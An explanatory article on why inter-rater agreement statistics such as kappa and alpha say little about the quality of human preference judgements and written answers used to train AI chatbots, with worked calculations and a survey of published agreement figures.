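# Why inter-rater agreement says little about preference judgements and written answers, and what is measured instead

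## What do agreement statistics measure, and what do they assume?

Developers of AI chatbots pay people for two kinds of work. In a preference task, a person sees two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is better. For example, if a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, one response might give five numbered steps and the other a short paragraph with a warning about bleach. The rater picks one, or declares a tie if the task allows ties. In a production task, the person writes the text, such as the answer a good chatbot should give to the carpet question, or a prompt, summary or translation. Developers train and test their models on both kinds of data, so they want to check its quality. A common way is to give the same items to several people and compute a statistic of inter-rater agreement, which measures the extent to which they give each item the same label.

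These statistics developed around a different kind of work, such as marking parts of speech, where each item has a correct label. In "she will book a table" the word "book" is a verb, and in "he read the book" it is a noun. An annotator who marks the first as a noun has made a mistake, and the label from a second annotator using the same manual will probably reveal it.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

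The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which the labels match. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. Two raters, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. Each cell of the table counts the items that received that pair of labels:

| | Owen answers 0 | Owen answers 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meg answers 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
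| Meg answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Meg and Owen match on six of the ten items, five where both answered 0 and one where both answered 1, so their percent agreement is 60%. But both mostly answered 0, Meg eight times and Owen six. If each had assigned those same labels at random, they would on average have both answered 0 on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of items and both answered 1 on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so they would have agreed on 56% by chance.

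Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses the observed agreement (Po) relative to this chance agreement (Pe):

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The top of the fraction is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached beyond chance. For Meg and Owen, kappa is 0.04 / 0.44, or 0.09. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

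Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Observed disagreement (Do) is 4 items in 10, or 0.40. The disagreement expected by chance (De) is the probability that two labels drawn from all twenty (fourteen 0s and six 1s) would differ. This is (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) = 0.442, which makes alpha 0.095.

The two results are close, but kappa and alpha calculate chance agreement differently. Kappa uses each rater's own label frequencies, while alpha uses the pooled labels. James (2026) is therefore not quite right to call them mathematically equivalent when two raters label every item and the categories have no order, in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for research on language technology. Because alpha pools the labels, it approaches an older coefficient, Scott's pi, when there are many items, as Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) point out in *Answering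 the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. If Meg and Owen kept the same pattern over 1,000 items, kappa would stay at 0.09 and alpha would drop to 0.048. In practice the gap is usually small, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. Fleiss' kappa, which many researchers report when they have more than two raters, also pools the labels, despite its name.

Alpha adds flexibility because it works with any number of raters, missing labels and any measure of distance between labels (in principle even a distance between two whole texts). The choice of distance can change the result a great deal. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha is 0.48 if every mismatch counts the same, but 0.76 if the formula takes the order of the steps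 into account, so that a near miss counts less than a wide one.

### Why kappa can be low when raw agreement is high

There is a strong case for correcting agreement for chance when comparing studies whose labels differ. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), an influential survey, gives two reasons. First, two people labelling at random will match half the time with two equally common categories but only a third of the time with three, so raw agreement favours schemes with fewer categories. Second, chance agreement rises when some categories are much more common than others. If 95% of utterances in a set of dialogues are statements and 5% are requests for information, two coders labelling at random in those proportions would match on 90.5% of them, so coders who agree on 90% have done slightly worse than chance.

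This is also why a low kappa can occur with high raw agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators picked the winner of two-way contests and also answered yes-or-no questions. Kappa was nearly the same for the contests (0.421) and for one of the questions, "Complete" (0.411), but raw agreement differed. Pairs of annotators made the same pick 72.1% of the time on the contests, and agreed about 88% of the time on "Complete". The 88% is calculated from the question's kappa and its 11.8% rate of yes answers.

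Artstein and Poesio think the low value is appropriate. They argue that reliability implies raters can tell the categories apart, and that when one category dominates, raters can agree on most items without doing so. They show that when a category is rare, kappa is close to the share of items one rater puts in that category that the other rater puts there too. The annotators agreed that most cases were not complete, but when one marked a case "Complete", a second did the same about 48% of the time.

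Others see a low coefficient as a possible distortion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models that grade the safety of model outputs, reports percent agreement alongside alpha and kappa because lopsided labels can lower both coefficients even when judges often agree. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that depends less on how common each label is, and it is 0.846 for the "Complete" answers. The 0.411 is still a concern for someone who wants to find the complete cases, but the 88% is somewhat reassuring if only most of the labels need to be right.

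### The usual cut-offs and where they came from

Most researchers use one of two scales to judge whether a coefficient is high enough. On the scale of the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff's scale is stricter. A value of 0.8 or more counts as reliable, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions, and data with a lower value should be rejected. A coefficient of 0.62 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but grounds for rejecting the data on Krippendorff's.

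Neither scale has much justification. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, drew up their bands to discuss a single example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted the records of 218 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists gave the same diagnosis for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for that example, and gave no argument for where they placed the boundaries.

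The 0.8 rule has a slightly better basis. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces it to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the social-science method of sorting texts into categories. Krippendorff had observed that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when the coding had a reliability below 0.8. Carletta carried the rule into computational linguistics in 1996 when urging the field to adopt kappa, although researchers there were using a different coefficient and using their data for a different purpose. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff proposed the lower threshold very cautiously and later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Based on their own annotation projects, they favoured 0.8 if a threshold was needed, but they called deciding what is adequate "little more than a black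 art" and doubted that one number could suit all purposes.

Reidsma and Carletta tested the 0.8 rule by simulation. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human coders, and trained a neural network on part of the resulting data. When the coders' errors were random, the network learned the true pattern even at very low kappas, because the errors had no pattern to learn. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned the overuse too, and its test scores overstated its real performance. Where the true pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. The form of the disagreement mattered more than its amount, which is all a single coefficient measures. The simulation covered only one kind of systematic error, but that is enough to show that a kappa above 0.8 doesn't guarantee good data.

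The cut-offs are still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable and one above 0.8 strong. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), a paper on document search, uses 0.667 as the threshold for "acceptable" and 0.8 for "high", but then describes an alpha of 0.81 as almost perfect, a label from the Landis and Koch scale. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) rejects that scale as a standard for AI judges and calls its use there a category error. The minimums it proposes instead, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.80 depending on the stakes, are very close to Krippendorff's. A significance test doesn't solve the problem either. Hayes and Krippendorff consider it irrelevant whether agreement beats chance, because data can beat chance comfortably and still be far too unreliable to use.

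### The assumptions behind the numbers

Artstein and Poesio describe the set-up that all these coefficients share: a set of items, a set of categories, and a set of coders who give each item exactly one category. The arithmetic requires little more than that. One could compute kappa on people's favourite colours for each day of the week. Further assumptions come in when someone reads the result as a measure of data quality, and it helps to have them in the open:

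- **A fixed set of labels.** Everyone chooses from the same list, so it is clear what counts as a match.
- **One intended label per item.** Reidsma and Carletta start from the idea that in theory each item has one correct label, though they add that coders sometimes diverge so much that one wonders.
- **Interchangeable raters.** Hayes and Krippendorff want observers who work independently from common instructions, and who are ordinary enough that another researcher could find similar people elsewhere. It should make no difference which of them labelled what.
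- **Disagreement as error.** For Hayes and Krippendorff, the worry is that data reflect the quirks of the people who made them and not the properties of the items. Any mismatch raises the observed disagreement in alpha, whatever its cause.

Part-of-speech marking fits these assumptions fairly well, although linguists have raised doubts even there. A preference task also has a fixed set of labels, since every rater chooses the first response, the second or perhaps a tie. But there is no single intended label when both responses are acceptable and the question is which one a person likes better. Some pairs do have a right answer. For example, if one of the carpet answers recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, the other is better. Raters also aren't interchangeable when the developer wants to learn what a varied public prefers. A professional cleaner and a student in a hurry may want different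 answers, and the developer may have recruited them for that reason, so they can disagree without either making an error.

A production task violates the first assumption. Nobody can list the possible answers to the carpet question in advance, and two competent writers will almost never produce the same words, so there are no shared labels to count. There is also no single intended answer, and two texts can differ without either being wrong. Writers differ in skill and knowledge too, which makes it hard to treat them as interchangeable.

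### Reliability and validity

Inter-rater agreement is evidence only of reliability, which means getting the same result again, and not of validity, which means measuring what one set out to measure. If the instructions for a preference task told raters to choose the longer response, agreement would be close to perfect, but the data would contain almost no information about which response is better. Agreement is also evidence of only one kind of reliability, which is whether different people produce the same labels. It doesn't show whether one person would give the same label on another day.

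Artstein and Poesio say that good agreement cannot ensure validity, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. They still consider reliability a prerequisite for showing validity, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. James agrees that high agreement does not ensure validity, and adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. But James says low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the item or legitimate differences in interpretation, rather than poor data.

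Witnesses who contradict each other about a single event cannot all be right, but two people who prefer different answers about a carpet can both be reporting their preferences correctly. Whether low agreement counts against the data therefore depends on whether each item has one intended label, which cannot be determined from a coefficient computed from the labels. James recommends that researchers publish evidence of validity alongside their agreement figures, such as examples of ambiguous cases or comparisons with an outside reference.

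## How often do people agree on which response is better?

When two people compare the same pairs of AI responses, they typically make the same choice 60% to 80% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so people agree clearly more often than chance, but often not enough to meet the cut-offs researchers use for labelling tasks. Published figures are hard to compare because decisions such as how to count ties can change a figure by almost 20 points.

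### Figures from 2022 and 2023

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on the judgements of about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that these contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data.

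Anthropic's figure of about 63% is instead the average agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, on about 320 examples. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor, but they suspected that the examples were a bad sample, because the model they had trained to predict crowdworkers' choices did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

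Only one crowdworker judged each of Anthropic's pairs, so the original data can't show how often two would have agreed. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) later had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness data, with no option to declare a tie. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, and the new choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Many of the replies were weak by today's standards. When a user asked for flavourings for beef patties, at least one participant chose a reply that rambled about mayonnaise and its use as a weapon over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

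The participants had to move a mouse over blurred text to read it, which let the researchers track their reading. People who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree with others. Pairs who disagreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who agreed, but more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315). This suggests that some disagreements came from difficult choices rather than from skipping the text, although the differences were small and people don't normally read this way.

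The third early source is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for testing chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models and told them to use the tie button sparingly. On the first part of each question, they agreed 63% of the time when ties were counted and 81% when ties were excluded.

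### More recent datasets

Newer studies often involve longer or more specialised material. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of realistic work tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers 5,651 pairs of research reports. *HEART* (2026) covers 42,000 comparisons of replies in emotional-support conversations, some by people and some by models. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), Song, Wu and colleagues asked caregivers and other specialists which of two AI caregivers had responded better to a simulated dementia patient. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on making models both safe and helpful, includes a much smaller test with 50 prompts.

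*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has 40,476 samples, some from specialists in science, code and languages other than English. It is part of a series from the chip company NVIDIA. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, Lambert names that series as the largest recent release of human preference data.

| Study | Who judged | What they compared | Ties | Agreement |
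|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Contractors | Four to nine responses per prompt | Encouraged | 72.6%; 77.3% in a second group |
| Bai and colleagues (2022) | Crowdworkers against researchers | Two chatbot replies | Left out | About 63% |
| Zheng and colleagues (2023) | Mostly graduate students | Answers from six chatbots | Allowed, but discouraged | 63% with ties; 81% without |
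| *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) | Annotators, including specialists | Two responses | Graded scale | Weighted kappa 0.89 |
| *GDPval* (2025) | Experts in the occupation | Finished pieces of work | Ranking | 71% |
| de Langis and colleagues (2025) | Three crowdworkers per pair | Pairs from Anthropic's data | Not allowed | Alpha 0.25; 59% match with original labels |
| *HEART* (2026) | 15 annotators | Emotional-support replies | Five-point scale | Fleiss' kappa 0.673 |
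| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* (2026) | Three experts per pair | Research reports | Two options, judging by the figures | Fleiss' kappa 0.428; 71.4% |
| Song and colleagues (2026) | Three caregivers or specialists per pair | Dementia-care responses | Allowed | Fleiss' kappa 0.52; alpha 0.59 |
| *SHARD* (2026) | Three crowdworkers per pair | Helpfulness of two responses | Allowed | Kappa 0.48 |

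The numbers in the last column differ partly because people agreed more in some studies than in others, but also because the researchers counted different things. Ranking these datasets by that column would therefore be a mistake.

### How ties change the result

MT-Bench shows the effect of ties most clearly, because Zheng and colleagues calculated everything both ways. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. They also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as a judge. GPT-4 saw each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and if its verdict changed with the order they counted it as a tie. These are the results for the first part of each question:

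| | Ties and inconsistent votes kept | Ties and inconsistent votes dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| A person and GPT-4 | 66% | 85% |
| Two judges voting at random | 33% | 50% |

The second part gave similar results: 67% and 82% for two people, and 66% and 85% for a person and GPT-4.

About 454 of the 721 pairs of human votes matched (63%) when ties were counted, and about 388 of 479 matched (81%) when ties were dropped. The 242 dropped pairs each included at least one vote for a tie. In about 66 of them both people voted for a tie, and in the other 176 or so one person voted for a tie and the other picked a winner. People therefore disagreed about whether there was a winner about twice as often as they disagreed about which response won. The 81% is a fair measure of how often two people pick the same winner when both see one, but it leaves out a third of the comparisons,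 probably the closest ones.

Part of the gap arises because random judges match less often when they have three options. Putting the random-judge rates into the formula for kappa gives about 0.44 with ties and 0.62 without, so correcting for chance narrows the gap but does not close it. These values are only rough equivalents of kappa, because real raters don't use the options equally often.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but Zheng and colleagues explain that this can happen even if GPT-4 is no better a judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people matches, but if GPT-4 votes A, it matches two of the three people. Newer models have not agreed with people more often. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested three more recent models and found that they agreed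 with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. However, its dataset left out prompts with an objectively correct answer, so these results aren't directly comparable with those from MT-Bench.

Wu and Aji (2023) found much lower agreement in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, and others were short, were badly written or contained planted factual errors. Crowdworkers, a group of experts and two AI judges then compared the answers, with ties allowed. Cohen's kappa was 0.08 between the crowdworkers and the experts, 0.09 to 0.14 between people and the AI judges, and 0.51 between the two AI judges.

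Wu and Aji recognised that this seemed to contradict MT-Bench's agreement of about 80% between people and AI judges, and they attributed the difference to ties. Including ties and inconsistent votes lowers the MT-Bench figure to about 60%, which they called slightly better than random guessing and consistent with their own results. But random guessing among three options gives 33% agreement, so 60% is well above chance and corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4, still far from 0.1.

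Ties therefore explain only part of the difference, and much of the rest probably comes from the answers. The MT-Bench models varied widely in ability, while two of Wu and Aji's answers might differ only in a made-up name or a wrong number. Their crowdworkers also did little fact-checking.

### How the statistic and the number of options change it

Different statistics can give very different impressions of the same votes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs of reports, two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428. In *SHARD*, the three crowdworkers gave three different answers on only one of the 50 pairs, yet kappa was 0.48, which might suggest a lot of confusion.

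If people chose each of the two options about equally often, the alpha of 0.25 that de Langis and colleagues found means that two people agreed about 63% of the time, which is nearly the same as Anthropic's result. However, de Langis and colleagues compared crowdworkers with each other, while Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers.

When most items get the same label, kappa can also fall far more than raw agreement. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, agreement on which of two responses is better was 78.1%, with a kappa of 0.606. Annotators also marked whether a response left something out, which they said of only 16.5% of responses. Agreement on that question was 75.8%, but kappa was 0.120.

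Giving partial credit for near misses also raises the agreement score for preferences. Song and colleagues got an alpha of 0.59 when they treated a tie as the midpoint between the two possible winners, compared with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for the same votes.

The 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* depends even more on partial credit. Its raters said how much better one response was, and the researchers used quadratic weights, which penalise each disagreement by the square of its size. A gap of two steps on the scale counts four times as much as a gap of one. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.95 steps. If individual raters' scores varied as much, two unrelated raters would have an average squared difference of 2 × 1.95², or about 7.6. A weighted kappa of 0.89 means that the actual average was 11% of that, or about 0.84. Raters who differed by one step on 84% of the samples and agreed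 exactly on only 16% would produce this result. The real raters may well have agreed exactly more often, but the 0.89 doesn't show that they did, and is better evidence that they rarely held strongly opposite views.

Some published agreement figures also come from data that has been checked and corrected. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor's quality checks, which included at least two human reviews of each annotation.

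Raters also agree less often when they have more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study, people picked the best of four outputs. The researchers and the hired labellers made the same choice 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Chance agreement among four options is 25%, so 46% is about 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, the same as 64% would be with two options.

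### How the raters, the question and the responses change it

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) compared votes from visitors to a public website, who choose between anonymous chatbots, with the judgements of two experts. Visitors agreed with an expert between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, but on only 79.4% of those between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paper attributes most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. But expertise does not guarantee high agreement, since the occupational experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors.

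The difference in quality between the responses affects agreement at least as much as who judges them. In the dementia-care study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.78 when raters compared the researchers' trained model with the small model it was built from, and 0.43 when they compared it with GPT-5.4. In the closer comparison, the raters' written explanations showed that some cared more about natural conversation and others more about calming the patient and making safe progress with the care task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), agreement between labellers and researchers on comparisons of summaries similarly ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeller's skill and the difficulty of the comparison, even though the researchers excluded votes of indifference.

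The subject has a smaller effect. For the research reports, kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts.

Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. To give an overall preference, a person has to decide how much each quality matters, and people can differ on that even if they agree on both qualities.

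People judging professional work can agree almost perfectly when they check specific criteria instead of choosing the better response. *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, applies GDPval's agreement metric to pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria. Human raters agreed on 99.8% of these verdicts, compared with 71% for the overall comparisons in *GDPval*. The tasks and raters also differed, so the change of question may not account for the whole gap.

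### How the figures compare with the usual cut-offs

Among the studies in the main table, percent agreement ranges from 59% to 81%, and coefficients that give no partial credit range from 0.25 to 0.673. Wu and Aji report a lower coefficient, 0.08, and HelpSteer3-Preference reports a higher one, 0.89, which is weighted to give partial credit.

When raters have two options and choose them equally often, kappa is twice the percent agreement minus one. Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667 therefore requires about 83% agreement, and his higher threshold of 0.8 requires 90%. Of the studies in the table, only *HEART* and *HelpSteer3-Preference* clear the lower threshold, and only *HelpSteer3-Preference* clears the higher one, partly because its agreement score is weighted. MT-Bench falls just short of the lower threshold even when ties are excluded.

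InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if raters seldom used ties. On Krippendorff's scale, data with a kappa that low should be rejected. OpenAI still trained a model on the data, and labellers preferred that model's outputs to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues had also trained the model on answers that people wrote, but adding the comparisons improved it further. The second group of labellers ranked the models in much the same way as the first.

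## What does an agreement score on preferences depend on?

An agreement score on preferences depends heavily on which pairs of responses the raters saw. The same raters, working with the same care, will score high on pairs where nearly everyone has the same favourite and close to zero on pairs that divide opinion.

### From the preference share to kappa

Suppose 70% of a large pool of raters would choose the numbered steps for getting wine out of a carpet, and 30% would choose the short paragraph. Pick two raters at random. Both choose the steps with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both choose the paragraph with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. In general, if p is the preference share, meaning the proportion of raters who would choose one given response over the other, then

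agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This holds however carefully the raters read.

Kappa also needs a figure for chance agreement. Suppose the software shows the two responses side by side in random order and records each choice as "left" or "right". A rater's favourite is equally likely to appear on either side, so each rater chooses left about half the time, and two people choosing sides at random would match on half the pairs. Putting one half into the formula for kappa gives

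κ = (agreement − ½) / (1 − ½) = 2 × agreement − 1

and replacing agreement with p² + (1 − p)² turns this into

κ = (2p − 1)²

The quantity 2p − 1 is the margin by which one response beats the other. With a 70 to 30 split the margin is 0.4, and its square is 0.16. For a dataset of many pairs, kappa is the average of the squared margins. These are the values if every pair in a dataset divided opinion in the same way:

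| Split of opinion | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 50% | 0 |
| 60 to 40 | 52% | 0.04 |
| 70 to 30 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 80 to 20 | 68% | 0.36 |
| 90 to 10 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 0.81 |

Because kappa depends on the square of the margin, close pairs add almost nothing to it. A 60 to 40 split would be a landslide in an election, but it produces a kappa of only 0.04. If every pair had the same split, that split would have to be about 95 to 5 to reach Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8, and about 91 to 9 to reach his lower threshold of 0.667.

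Kappa depends on how the size of the majority varies between pairs, as well as on its average. If opinion divides 75 to 25 on every pair, kappa is 0.25. If half the pairs are unanimous and the other half divide evenly, the average majority is still 75%, but kappa is 0.50.

The annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* agreed on winners 72.1% of the time. The formula gives a kappa of 0.44 for that rate, close to the published 0.421 (95% confidence interval 0.335 to 0.505). The two values differ slightly because Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from the labels people gave, which rarely divide exactly in half. Given 72.1% agreement, the average majority would be about 83% if all the contests were equally lopsided, and 72% if every contest were either unanimous or evenly split. The true average must be between the two.

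The calculation assumes that raters judge independently. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, far more often than on those they judged alone. The calculation also gives the same result whatever the cause of the split. A 70 to 30 split could mean that 30% of people firmly prefer the paragraph, or that everyone wavers and picks it three times in ten. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as repeat judgements.

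### The same raters on easy and hard pairs

In studies that keep the raters roughly constant and vary the pairs, agreement follows the pattern the formula predicts. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts to read reports by six AI research systems on computer-science questions. The experts ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts judged each comparison, and they agreed on 55.0% of the resulting pairs. They agreed on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst systems, and on 55.3% of pairs from the two best systems. If the six systems appeared equally often, the last two figures each rest on only about 40 comparisons, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

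Hwang and colleagues give this as one reason their agreement was lower than the 68% to 84% that similar studies reported on three or four systems. A reader who compared only the raw figures might conclude that their experts were careless.

Agreement among the OpenAI researchers who judged summaries also depended on where the summaries came from. They agreed about 65% of the time when both came from one model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. By the formula, kappa is 0.30 for the first kind of pair and 0.60 for the second.

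A translation competition provides another example, with many more judgements. The organisers of the 2010 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation included human translations among the machine outputs, partly to catch annotators who clicked at random. Annotators rated the human version at least as good as its rival about 96% of the time, so these pairs were very lopsided. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) recalculated agreement without these pairs, and kappa fell from 0.487 to 0.439, even though the annotators and their remaining votes were the same.

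At the other extreme, eight people in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) saw pairs of captioned images and chose the one whose caption fitted better. Their average agreement was 95% and their average kappa was 0.85. The majority also matched the reference ranking on every pair, which suggests most pairs had an obvious winner.

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes agreement as "a feature of the comparison itself". Medical statisticians have long known a version of this problem. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) defines reliability as the ability of an assessment to distinguish between patients in a particular population. The same amount of error therefore lowers kappa more when the patients are alike. A developer comparing two good chatbots has much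 the same problem as a clinic whose patients all have similar symptoms.

### How the coding of choices changes kappa

Even with the same raters and the same votes, kappa depends on what the researchers write down. Suppose two raters compare systems X and Y on 100 prompts, with the sides in random order. They choose the same response on 70 prompts, and each of them chooses X 80 times. The researchers can record the votes by position or by system:

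| Labels | Both give the first label | Both give the second label | They differ | Matches expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left / right | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50 | 0.40 |
| X / Y | 65 | 5 | 30 | 68 | 0.06 |

The raters agree on 70 of the 100 prompts either way. But when the labels are X and Y, two people who each chose X at random 80% of the time would match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of prompts on average. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06.

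The two values differ because they measure agreement against different baselines. With left–right coding, the baseline is raters who have no idea which response is better, so a shared liking for X counts as agreement. With X/Y coding, the baseline is raters who already favour X but ignore the individual responses, so kappa measures only whether the raters agree about the exceptions, the prompts on which Y did better. If 80% of people preferred X on each prompt, there would be no exceptions to agree about, and kappa would be 0.36 with left–right coding and 0 with X/Y coding.

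Neither value is the true kappa, and which is more useful depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether people prefer X should not subtract the raters' shared preference for X as if it were chance agreement. Someone who wants to use the data to train a model to tell good responses from bad ones to a particular prompt has more reason to worry about the 0.06. The raters may be reacting to something X always does, such as writing longer answers, or X may be better on almost every prompt. Kappa cannot distinguish these two explanations.

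In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of models, and the labels recorded which model won. The paper warns that such labels can lower kappa on subsets where one model won most of the samples. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of how presentation sways AI judges, leaves kappa out of its main results for a similar reason. It includes a set of pairs built so that the plainly presented answer should nearly always win, and human annotators agreed on 49 of 50 of them. If one annotator had chosen the plain answer all 50 times and the other 49 times, Cohen's kappa would be 0.

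The paper instead reports Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). As Vanbelle and colleagues explain, PABAK defines chance agreement as the agreement expected from two people tossing fair coins, so with two options it is always twice the proportion of agreement minus one. For example, 49 matches in 50 give 0.96. Using PABAK for labels that name the system therefore has the same effect as coding them as left or right with the sides in random order. This can be sensible, but the choice of what counts as chance can move the result from one end of the scale to the other.

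Many papers label the options "A" and "B" without specifying whether A is a system or a position. If the interface always puts the same system on the left, coding by system and coding by position are equivalent, and the raters in the example have an agreement score of 0.06 even though the labels are "left" and "right".

### What ties add

If raters can declare a tie, there are three ways to match, and chance agreement depends on how often people use the third. With random order and an overall share of ties t, chance agreement is

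t² + (1 − t)² / 2

This is 50% when nobody uses ties and drops to 33% when a third of votes are ties. Beyond that point it rises again.

Bojar and colleagues compared ways of estimating chance agreement for the translation competition. The organisers had assumed that "better", "worse" and "tied" were equally likely, which gives a chance agreement of 0.333. But annotators gave each translation one of five ranks, so a person clicking at random would produce ties only a fifth of the time, and chance agreement would be 0.36. In the actual votes, 16.8% of comparisons were ties, which raises chance agreement to 0.374. Kappa is 0.487 on the organisers' assumption and 0.454 with the actual tie rate. Bojar and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is small, but it is about two-thirds as large as the effect of removing the human translations.

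Whether raters can declare a tie has a larger effect on the observed agreement. Suppose no rater prefers either item in a pair. If they must choose one, they will agree half the time, and the pair will pull kappa towards zero. If they can declare a tie and all do so, they will agree completely, even though their opinions are the same as before.

People differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one annotator never called ties and another called them for 25.7% of pairs. Annotators who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus. The paper takes this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. It could also arise simply because someone who often calls ties will fail to match colleagues who seldom do, even if they all lean towards the same option.

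Researchers have to decide how to score cases where one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Hwang and colleagues report 55.0% agreement when they count these cases as disagreements, and 82.9% when they treat them more leniently.

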